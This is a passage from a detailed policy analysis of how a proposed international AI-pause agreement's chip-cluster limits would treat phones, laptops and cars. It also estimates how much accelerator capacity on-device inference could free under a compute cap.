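The bandwidth condition is also easy to meet if one adds up every connection. Twenty-six office PCs with one-gigabit-per-second network links have 26 gigabits per second between them. But the stated reason for the limit is that 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centers, which suggests that it was meant for a single connection. Either way, the 26 PCs would have far too little computing capacity to count.

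Even the mild duty to monitor sales is ambiguous, because the limit of 1 H100-equivalent could apply to each device or to each purchase. A per-device limit would affect almost no consumer products, except possibly XPeng's top G7, whose three chips may add up to 1.1 H100-equivalents. If the limit applies to each purchase, a school that orders 60 iPhones would exceed it.

### Devices that work together

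Whether pooled devices count as a cluster depends on the third condition, which concerns chips "networked to perform workloads together." On a broad reading, parked cars form a cluster if an operator distributes customers' requests among them, even if each car answers its requests alone. On a narrow reading, chips form a cluster only if they share one calculation, like the four Macs in Geerling's test, which each held part of a model.

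The broad reading fits the draft's purpose better, because the draft covers chips according to what they could run, and an operator that can send inference jobs to thousands of chips can usually send them other jobs too. On this reading, an operator would pass the threshold with its 64th Thor car or its 48th RTX 4090. Salad's network of rented gaming PCs is already far larger than that. Even a volunteer project such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers, could count as a cluster.

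The draft requires covered clusters to be in declared facilities, few enough for inspectors to monitor. A network of cars parked in a thousand private garages can't meet that requirement. Unless the technical body made an exception, the operator would have to shrink the network below the limit or close it, and a government couldn't use a larger one to relieve its data centers.

A very broad reading of the definition would also cause problems for routing. An iPhone that passes a hard request to Apple's servers is networked with them, and the phone and the servers complete the task together. The phone would then be part of the servers' cluster and would have to be in the same facility. This is surely unintended, but the definition doesn't exclude it. An agreement meant to preserve routing would have to state that a user's device doesn't join a cluster by sending it requests.

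### Sales, repairs and exports

Several other articles refer to "AI chips" without the limit of 16. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and wait for approval. The technical body would track every newly made AI chip until it reached a declared cluster. Owners couldn't destroy a broken AI chip without supervision, or resell parts of it without permission.

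If a phone's NPU is an AI chip, these rules would apply whenever a phone is sold or recycled. But in the commentary, Scher and colleagues treat smartphone chips as a separate product that inspectors can easily tell apart from AI chips, because current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Phones lack that kind of memory, but their NPUs do have such circuits.

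The main definition also leaves it unclear whether phone chips would count. A phone's NPU is normally one part of a larger chip that also runs the screen, the camera and the apps, so the chip as a whole isn't primarily for AI. The draft leaves a more precise definition to an annex that nobody has written yet, and it has no equivalent of the marketing test in US export rules, which would settle most of these cases.

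Even if phone processors didn't count as AI chips, the draft would require authorization to sell them to countries outside the agreement. This rule applies to all advanced chips, which include every chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better. The main processor of any recent phone falls in that group. Sales between member countries would remain unrestricted.

### The memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed also counting a group of chips as a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The latest version of the report includes this limit.

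Phones have little computing capacity for the memory they carry, so they would reach the new limit much sooner than the old one:

1,280 GB ÷ 8 GB = 160 phones

253,440 TPP ÷ 280 TPP = about 905 phones

The difference is even larger for Macs. The table shows roughly how many connected devices would reach each limit, using the capacities estimated in earlier sections.

| Device | Compute limit | Memory limit |
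|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro, 8 GB | 905 | 160 |
| Basic Copilot+ PC, 16 GB | 792 | 80 |
| Mac with M4 Max, 128 GB | 487 | 10 |
| Mac with M5 Ultra, 512 GB | 127 | 3 |
| Car with DRIVE Thor, 64 GB | 63 | 20 |

Geerling's four Macs had about 1.5 terabytes of memory between them, so they would have been a covered cluster. They cost less than $50,000, so the argument that few individuals could afford a covered cluster, which is based on a price of $500,000, doesn't work for them.

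The limit may not apply to these devices, depending on what "accelerator memory" means. The definition doesn't specify a type of memory, but MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which phones, Macs and these cars don't have. A regulator would also have to decide how much of a phone's or Mac's shared memory to count.

### Doubts about controlling consumer hardware

Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor people's own computers. They write that it is unclear whether governments could, and that it would be morally undesirable. But they see a danger that governments might one day have a reason to try. According to an estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third of the previous year's amount. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the cluster limit at the same rate. Starting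 from 16 H100-equivalents, the limit would fall to the computing power of one Thor car in less than four years and of one iPhone in a little over six.

This is the authors' main argument for restricting research as well as chips. If research continued, an agreement might not be able to exempt phones for long. The calculation assumes that the past rate continues and that a phone could carry out such training, though its memory and heat limits make it poorly suited to the task. The authors also warn that a single discovery could reduce the computing needed much faster.

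The draft focuses on training because its authors judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They write that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. Exempting devices would then be much harder to defend, because any phone or laptop able to run the model would be a risk.

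Other proposals mostly avoid consumer hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from its own analysis. Three of the eight set a limit on computing speed above which monitoring or licensing begins, and MIRI's is the lowest. *A Narrow Path* sets its limit at 10¹⁷ operations per second, and *Keep the Future Human* sets its limit at 10¹⁸. For 16-bit operations, these limits equal the speed of about 100 and 1,000 H100s, or roughly 5,700 and 57,000 iPhones.

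The higher the limit, the more gaming cards it takes to reach it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so inspectors verifying the use of tens of AI chips would also have to be sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 such cards. By the same ratio, MIRI's limit corresponds to 48 cards, which is in the range that the paper considers a problem.

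*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) goes further and suggests exempting consumer graphics cards altogether. The paper argues that restricting them would burden trade and administration, and that recalling the cards people already own would probably be impractical. It also predicts that intelligence agencies and inspectors would notice if a state or a large company used consumer cards on a large scale. That prediction concerns a single buyer with many cards and doesn't address millions of people who each run a model on their own phone.

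### Four ways to count devices

Whether a cap should count devices depends on its purpose. A phone that answers its owner's questions hardly matters if governments want to prevent dangerous training, but it adds to the total if they want to limit how much AI a country can use. Governments could exempt devices, estimate their total capacity, register the most powerful ones, or register the companies that pool them.

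An exemption costs almost nothing and doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy. But the government wouldn't know how much inference devices were doing, and a blanket exemption would also exempt fleets like the one Musk described. Shavit would exempt data-center chips that individuals buy, as long as they remain a small fraction of the total. Phones and PCs might meet the same condition at first but later exceed it, because a cap gives people a reason to run more inference on their own hardware.

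A government could instead estimate the total from shipments. It would multiply the number of devices sold by their average capacity and subtract those that people have retired. Market research firms already collect most of the data, and nobody would need to know who owns which phone. The US figures for the second quarter of 2026 give a sense of the scale. If the 9 million AI PCs shipped in that quarter all had the minimum Copilot+ NPU:

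9,000,000 × 320 ÷ 15,840 = about 182,000 H100-equivalents

That total, from one quarter's PCs, is more than three times the three-year allocation of a middle-tier country under the AI Diffusion Rule. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because many AI PCs have slower NPUs and makers don't always state whether their figures assume sparsity.

A bigger problem is that a total in TPP greatly overstates how much inference personal devices do. A government that subtracted this total from its accelerator allowance would give up working accelerators to offset laptops that are mostly used for other things. Shipment estimates are useful for following a trend, but they are a poor basis for deductions. They would also miss any pooling, because sales figures don't show whether a car runs inference for other people overnight.

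The threshold for a register of powerful devices would determine which devices it includes. A threshold of 1 H100-equivalent would include almost no consumer products. A threshold of a quarter of that would include the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and probably cars with DRIVE Thor, but not ordinary phones and laptops, which are by far the most numerous devices.

Such a register would be hard to maintain. If it contained 10 million devices and owners had to confirm their entries every 90 days, as governments would for clusters under the MIRI draft, officials would receive about 40 million reports a year. People also sell used graphics cards to one another, and some would forget to report the sale. Records are incomplete even for data-center chips, which companies buy in bulk. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips to the company that owned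 them. A register of home computers would almost certainly be less complete.

It would also tell the government who has a powerful computer at home. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that an international register of AI chips could address privacy concerns by covering only particular chips, or only volumes large enough that individuals' privacy is less at stake. A limit on volume would exempt someone who buys one gaming card but not a company that buys 500.

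Registering operators applies that idea to pooled devices. A company such as Tesla or Salad would have to report once its network exceeded a set capacity, perhaps MIRI's 16 H100-equivalents. Unlike MIRI's draft, this rule would let the devices stay in homes and garages. It would add little work, because there are few such companies and they already need to know which devices are available, what work each has done and how much to pay its owner. They could report monthly totals by device type and country without handing over names or addresses.

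Payment records would help auditors check the totals, and an operator could report hours of actual use, which is a better measure of inference than theoretical capacity. Some errors would remain. For example, the owner of a gaming PC might sign up with two networks, and both would count the PC. Governments would also have to agree whether a car in France that answers questions from Germany uses up the capacity of France, Germany or the operator's home country.

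Current rules offer little guidance on this. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing instruments for governing computing power were designed for training, and it treats marketplaces and intermediaries as a distinct source of failure in governing inference. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, but only two would require providers of computing power to check who their customers are.

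An operator register would miss people who run models only for themselves, and they account for most on-device inference today. This omission is harmless for a cap aimed at training, but a government capping total use could roughly estimate the uncounted part from device shipments, without registering anyone's phone.

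## How much relief devices could give under a cap

On paper, phones have an enormous amount of computing power. At a TPP of 280 each, 1 billion phones like the iPhone 16 Pro add up to:

1,000,000,000 × 280 ÷ 15,840 = about 17.7 million H100-equivalents

The world's stock of AI accelerators is about the same size. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Data centers need time to install new chips, so about 16 million were probably running by then, or 12 million if installation took longer. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

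It isn't clear that a billion phones this fast exist. Gemini Nano was available on 140 million devices in April 2026. A Samsung executive expected more than 400 million Galaxy devices to have AI features by the end of 2025, according to *AI beyond data centers* (2025), a report in favor of on-device AI by the consultancy Access Partnership. Some of those features may run in a data center, so the 400 million may include phones that can't run a language model.

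### Why the paper total misleads

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's maximum speed on 8-bit numbers. Its *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy, because real performance can differ from the specifications. The error is much larger for phones. When both run an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, an H100 serving 100 users does the work of about 750 phones, so a billion phones equal about 1.3 million H100s. (The earlier figure of more than 500 phones assumed the H100 ran the model at 16 bits.)

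The devices also aren't available all day. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) argues that phones and laptops together rival the cloud because there are billions of them and they sit idle for about eight hours a day. Counting only those hours would cut the 1.3 million to about 450,000, and heat would cut it further. The paper also notes that a laptop sold with 32 to 64 gigabytes of memory often has 10 or less available for training a model.

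Even the figure of 450,000 holds only if an operator fills the idle hours with other people's requests. A phone that works only for its owner is almost always idle. At the 37 seconds per query that the Stanford team measured, 20 queries a day take 12 minutes, less than 1 percent of the day.

Theoretical calculations can also exaggerate demand. *lm-Meter* (2025) repeats an estimate that serving a model like GPT-4 to the whole world at 50 tokens per second per person would take 100 million H100s. At that rate, every person would get 4.3 million tokens a day. The estimate also assumes each H100 performs 60 trillion operations per second, about a sixteenth of its rated speed on 16-bit numbers.

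### Accelerators freed by a billion people

A better estimate starts with the queries that people would move to their devices. In the Stanford batching test, a B200 spent about 0.62 seconds on each Qwen3-8B query, so it could answer about 139,000 a day. If 1 billion people each moved 20 queries a day to their own devices:

20,000,000,000 ÷ 139,000 = about 144,000 B200s

A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so this comes to roughly 326,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the fourth row.

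| Assumption | B200s freed | H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people, 20 queries a day, steady load | 144,000 | 326,000 | 2% |
| Peak load is twice the average | 287,000 | 653,000 | 4% |
| Devices replace Qwen3-235B, not Qwen3-8B | 916,000 | 2.1 million | 13% |
| Both of these changes | 1.8 million | 4.2 million | 26% |
| 140 million people, not 1 billion | 20,000 | 46,000 | 0.3% |

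An operator needs enough chips for the busiest hour. If people ask twice as many questions in that hour as on average, moving the questions to devices frees twice as many chips as it would in an average hour. The gain is smaller at other times, such as at night, when many of those chips would have been idle or running jobs that could wait.

The third row assumes that prices reflect accelerator time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list cloud prices of $0.138 per million output tokens for Qwen3-8B and $0.88 for Qwen3-235B, a ratio of 6.4. In the batching test, however, GPT-OSS-120B's results imply about 540 joules per query on a B200, roughly the same as Qwen3-8B, but it answers far more queries correctly. An operator short of chips could switch its easy queries to such a model first, and devices would then free little more capacity than in the first row.

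The size of OpenAI's fleet also makes the third and fourth rows look too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so roughly 870,000 went to inference for about a billion users, including those who run coding agents or make images. Moving all of that inference to devices would free about 5 percent of the 16 million. The estimate excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add a quarter to OpenAI's total.

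So running chat on devices would likely free a few percent of the world's accelerators as of late 2025. If the stock has tripled again since then, the same number of freed chips would make up a third as large a share.

### Phones, laptops and cars compared

The relief a device gives depends on how many queries it handles in place of the data center, not on how fast it runs. Twenty queries answered on a phone save the data center as much work as the same twenty answered on a laptop. A laptop gives more relief because it can hold a better model and so answer more of its owner's queries locally.

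| | Phone (iPhone 16 Pro) | Laptop (basic Copilot+ PC) | Parked car (DRIVE Thor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices per H100 by TPP | 57 | 50 | 4 |
| Devices per H100 when writing text | about 750 | about 345 | about 165, or 12 with full batches |
| Typical model at 4 bits | 4 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters | up to 70 billion, slowly |
| Queries it can answer | 38% | about 55% | not measured |
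| B200s freed per 100 million owners, at 20 queries a day | 5,500 | 7,900 | depends on the operator |
| Main limit | Heat and small models | Memory | Charging hours and owners' consent |

The fifth row is the number of B200s that 100 million people would free, multiplied by the share of queries the device can answer. These figures are for perfect routing, so real ones would be lower. The two percentages also come from slightly different sets of questions.

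Cars are the only devices in the table that could plausibly replace accelerators by serving people other than their owners, because an operator can send them enough requests to fill their batches. But the earlier estimate for the small fleet of about 5 million Teslas with AI4 was 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, at most a tenth of what a billion people would free by using their own phones and laptops. There are more phones than laptops, but laptops can do harder work and would probably add the most relief per device if memory prices fell.

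### Share of requests and share of computing

Because agents use so many tokens per request, devices could take over most requests and still remove little of the load. As an illustration, suppose that 80 percent of requests are easy and use 500 tokens each, while the other 20 percent go to agents and use 50,000 each. For every request, on average:

easy: 0.8 × 500 = 400 tokens

hard: 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 tokens

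400 ÷ 10,400 = 3.8%

Moving every easy request to a device would remove four-fifths of the requests but less than 4 percent of the tokens.

These numbers are invented, but real usage is about as uneven. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Accounts averaged 1.22 million tokens per active day, but the median appears to be about 79,000. If so, the half of account-days with the least usage made up at most 3.2 percent of the tokens (0.5 × 79 ÷ 1,223). OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and one account may serve a whole company, so usage probably varies less among ordinary chatbot users.

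Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If a billion people each moved 20 queries of 500 tokens to their devices every day, that would be 300 trillion tokens a month, about 9 percent of what Google alone handles. According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, that earlier total mostly reflects computing effort, not real use. Computing effort is the relevant measure for a country short of accelerators, but a small model uses much less of it per token than a large one.

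Easy requests also tend to be short. *Local-Splitter* (2026) tests seven ways to send fewer tokens to cloud models, using small synthetic samples that imitate real sessions. In general chat, about half of the requests are trivial, and prompts run from 500 to 4,000 tokens. When programmers ask for explanations of existing code, about 45 percent are trivial, and prompts run from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. When a program adds long retrieved documents to each prompt, about 20 percent are trivial, and prompts run from 10,000 to 40,000 tokens.

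However, token counts exaggerate the gap because agents resend the accumulated conversation at every step, as *TraceLab* (2026) describes. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a company's calls to Claude Opus carried about 480,000 prompt tokens each, but 99.3 percent of those were already in Anthropic's cache. Each call had about 3,400 new prompt tokens and the model wrote about 630 more, so less than 1 percent of the tokens needed full processing.

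Cached tokens still add work, though. With Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, the cache for a 200,000-token conversation is about as large as the model's weights, so generating each new token requires reading roughly twice as much data from memory. If nine-tenths of the agents' tokens in the illustration came from the cache and added no work, the easy requests would account for 29 percent of the computing. The true share in this example is therefore between 4 and 29 percent, still far below 80 percent.

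### Forecasts of a large shift

Access Partnership expects the computing needed for generative AI to grow 125-fold between 2024 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year. It projects that by 2030 demand for inference will reach 32.8 quettaFLOPs and data centers will supply 14.1, leaving a gap of 18.7. The gap reaches 98 percent of demand in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 23 percent in North America. Access Partnership proposes moving part of the work to billions of phones, PCs and other devices.

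A quettaFLOP is 10³⁰ operations. The report describes FLOPs as a speed per second, but the gap makes sense only as a total for the year, since no conceivable number of data centers could reach that speed. As a yearly total, it equals the output of about 300 million H100s at full 8-bit speed:

18.7 × 10³⁰ ÷ 31.5 million seconds ÷ 1,979 trillion = about 300 million

Matching that would take 17 billion iPhone 16 Pros, two for every person on Earth, all running at full advertised speed day and night. Phones will be faster by 2030, and PCs and cars would help, but owners would still use most of these devices for only a few minutes of inference a day. The regions with the largest gaps also have many of the cheapest phones.

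Access Partnership also claims that on-device AI cuts power use by up to 90 percent, which is a large part of its case for devices. The phone tests by Guégain and Coignion contradict this for servers that batch requests. With manufacturing included, the phones' estimated environmental impact was five to seven times the server's.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) claims that consumer hardware can already handle 70 to 80 percent of companies' inference. The paper calculates that an M4 Max can generate 10 to 11 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, while an H100 generates about 90 but costs 20 times as much and draws 40 times the power. These speeds are right for one user. But an H100 serving 50 users, each with a 2,000-token conversation, could generate about 2,400 tokens per second in total. That is more than 200 times the Mac's output, a much larger difference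 than the one in cost or power. The Mac is fast enough for a chat, as the paper points out, but speed alone doesn't show that it can do 70 percent of a company's work well.

In January 2026, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, called intelligence that runs locally on a device's chip "the biggest threat to a data centre," according to Mukesh (2026), in *'The Biggest Threat Is...'*. But Particle.news' *Perplexity CEO Says On-Device AI Is the Biggest Threat to Data Centers* reports that he also said no company had yet released a local model capable enough. When Perplexity released its own hybrid product eight months later, every task still started in the cloud. Elon Musk, quoted by Access Partnership, expects devices to become "edge nodes" for inference because networks lack the bandwidth to do everything on servers. Bandwidth may be a limit for video, but not for text.

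Saad-Falcon and colleagues make a better argument by comparing local AI with the personal computer, which took over work from mainframes once it was good enough for what people needed, without having to be faster or more efficient. Local models are nearly good enough for chat. But on the hardest sixth of the reasoning questions in the study, the success rate of local models rose only from 3.3 to 4.7 percent between 2023 and 2025.

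The shift from mainframes to PCs is a better guide to how many tasks could move to devices than to how much computing could. PCs took over word processing and spreadsheets, but companies kept building larger data centers for new kinds of work. AI could develop similarly, with devices answering most everyday questions while agents use most of the data-center accelerators. The evidence so far fits this outcome better than a mass move to devices or no move at all.

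### Relief measured in time

Growing demand eventually uses up whatever capacity devices free. If devices remove a share r of the load and demand grows by a factor of g each year, the load returns to its old level after t years, when:

(1 − r) × gᵗ = 1

t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − r)) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With threefold growth, removing 4 percent of the load gains 0.037 years, or two weeks. Removing 60 percent gains 0.83 years, or ten months.

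| Share of load removed | Demand grows 2.2-fold a year | 3-fold | 6.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 29% | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 60% | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |

The lowest growth rate is Access Partnership's forecast. The middle one is the growth of the world's accelerator stock in 2025, which measures supply but has probably tracked demand. The highest is the growth in Google's monthly tokens, from 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion in a year. The top two rows use the results of the illustration above. The third row would hold only if every request needed the same amount of computing and devices answered about as many requests as an ordinary computer could in the Stanford study.

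Even the 60 percent row overstates the relief if r refers only to inference. A company that uses half its computing for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, would reduce its total load by only 30 percent by moving 60 percent of its inference to devices, which gains about four months at threefold growth. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other kinds of AI that a chatbot on a phone doesn't replace, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

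The formula assumes that work shifts to devices only once. If local models keep improving, r rises and each increase gains more time. But if demand triples every year, devices would have to take over 67 percent of it within one year, 89 percent within two and 96 percent within three to keep the load on accelerators constant. Small models would have to become capable of nearly everything agents do, almost as fast as people found new work for agents.

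A cap would itself slow the growth of demand by making inference more expensive. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices for accelerators had already risen by about 30 percent that year, without any cap. If higher prices held growth to 1.5-fold a year, demand would take ten months to grow back after a 29 percent reduction and more than two years after a 60 percent reduction. The relief from devices would then last longer, but partly because people were using less AI than they otherwise would have.

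### When local answers are free

People pay almost nothing beyond electricity for answers from their own devices, though they do have to wait for them, so they may ask more questions. Suppose someone sends 20 queries a day to a data center, then gets a device that can answer 80 percent of them. If they keep asking 20, the data center handles four. If they start asking 40 because most are nearly free, the device answers 32 and the data center handles eight, so the data center's load falls by 60 percent instead of 80. A government that counted all 32 local answers as relief would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.7, because only 12 of them replaced data-center queries.

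Casual chatbot users may not change their habits much, since they often pay nothing now. But an agent that reads every incoming email all day would be expensive to run in the cloud, so most of the work it did on a laptop would be new rather than moved from a data center. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that always-on local agents could increase total energy use even if each query becomes more efficient, though they haven't quantified this. Such agents would add to the load on data-center accelerators only when they passed work to a larger model there.

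The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly use responds to price. At an elasticity of 1, a price cut of 1 percent raises use by about 1 percent, and total spending stays the same. Above 1, a price cut raises total spending. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that the short-run elasticity for language models is just above 1. They call the estimate preliminary and see limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads to greater total consumption. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects older estimates for cloud servers in general, which range from about 0.5 to 1.2. None of these estimates covers a price of zero.

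The estimates are more useful for predicting what happens to the accelerators freed when work moves to devices. Under a binding cap, the supply of accelerator time is fixed, so operators lower their prices until other customers use the freed capacity. If elasticity is constant at e and devices remove a share r of the load, the new price is the old one multiplied by (1 − r)^(1/e). At an elasticity of 1.1, removing 4 percent of the load lowers the price by under 4 percent, and removing 60 percent lowers it by 57 percent. At 0.5, the same reductions lower it by 8 and 84 percent. Few customers would notice the smaller price cuts, but the larger ones could substantially help hospitals, schools and small firms that the cap had priced out.

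Some buyers would use the lower price to switch to a better model. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, as quoted in asator's blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that firms did this as prices fell in 2025. The token-weighted median intelligence score of the models they used rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. If the same happened under a cap, companies that already use the largest models would take up much of the accelerator time that phones and laptops had freed.
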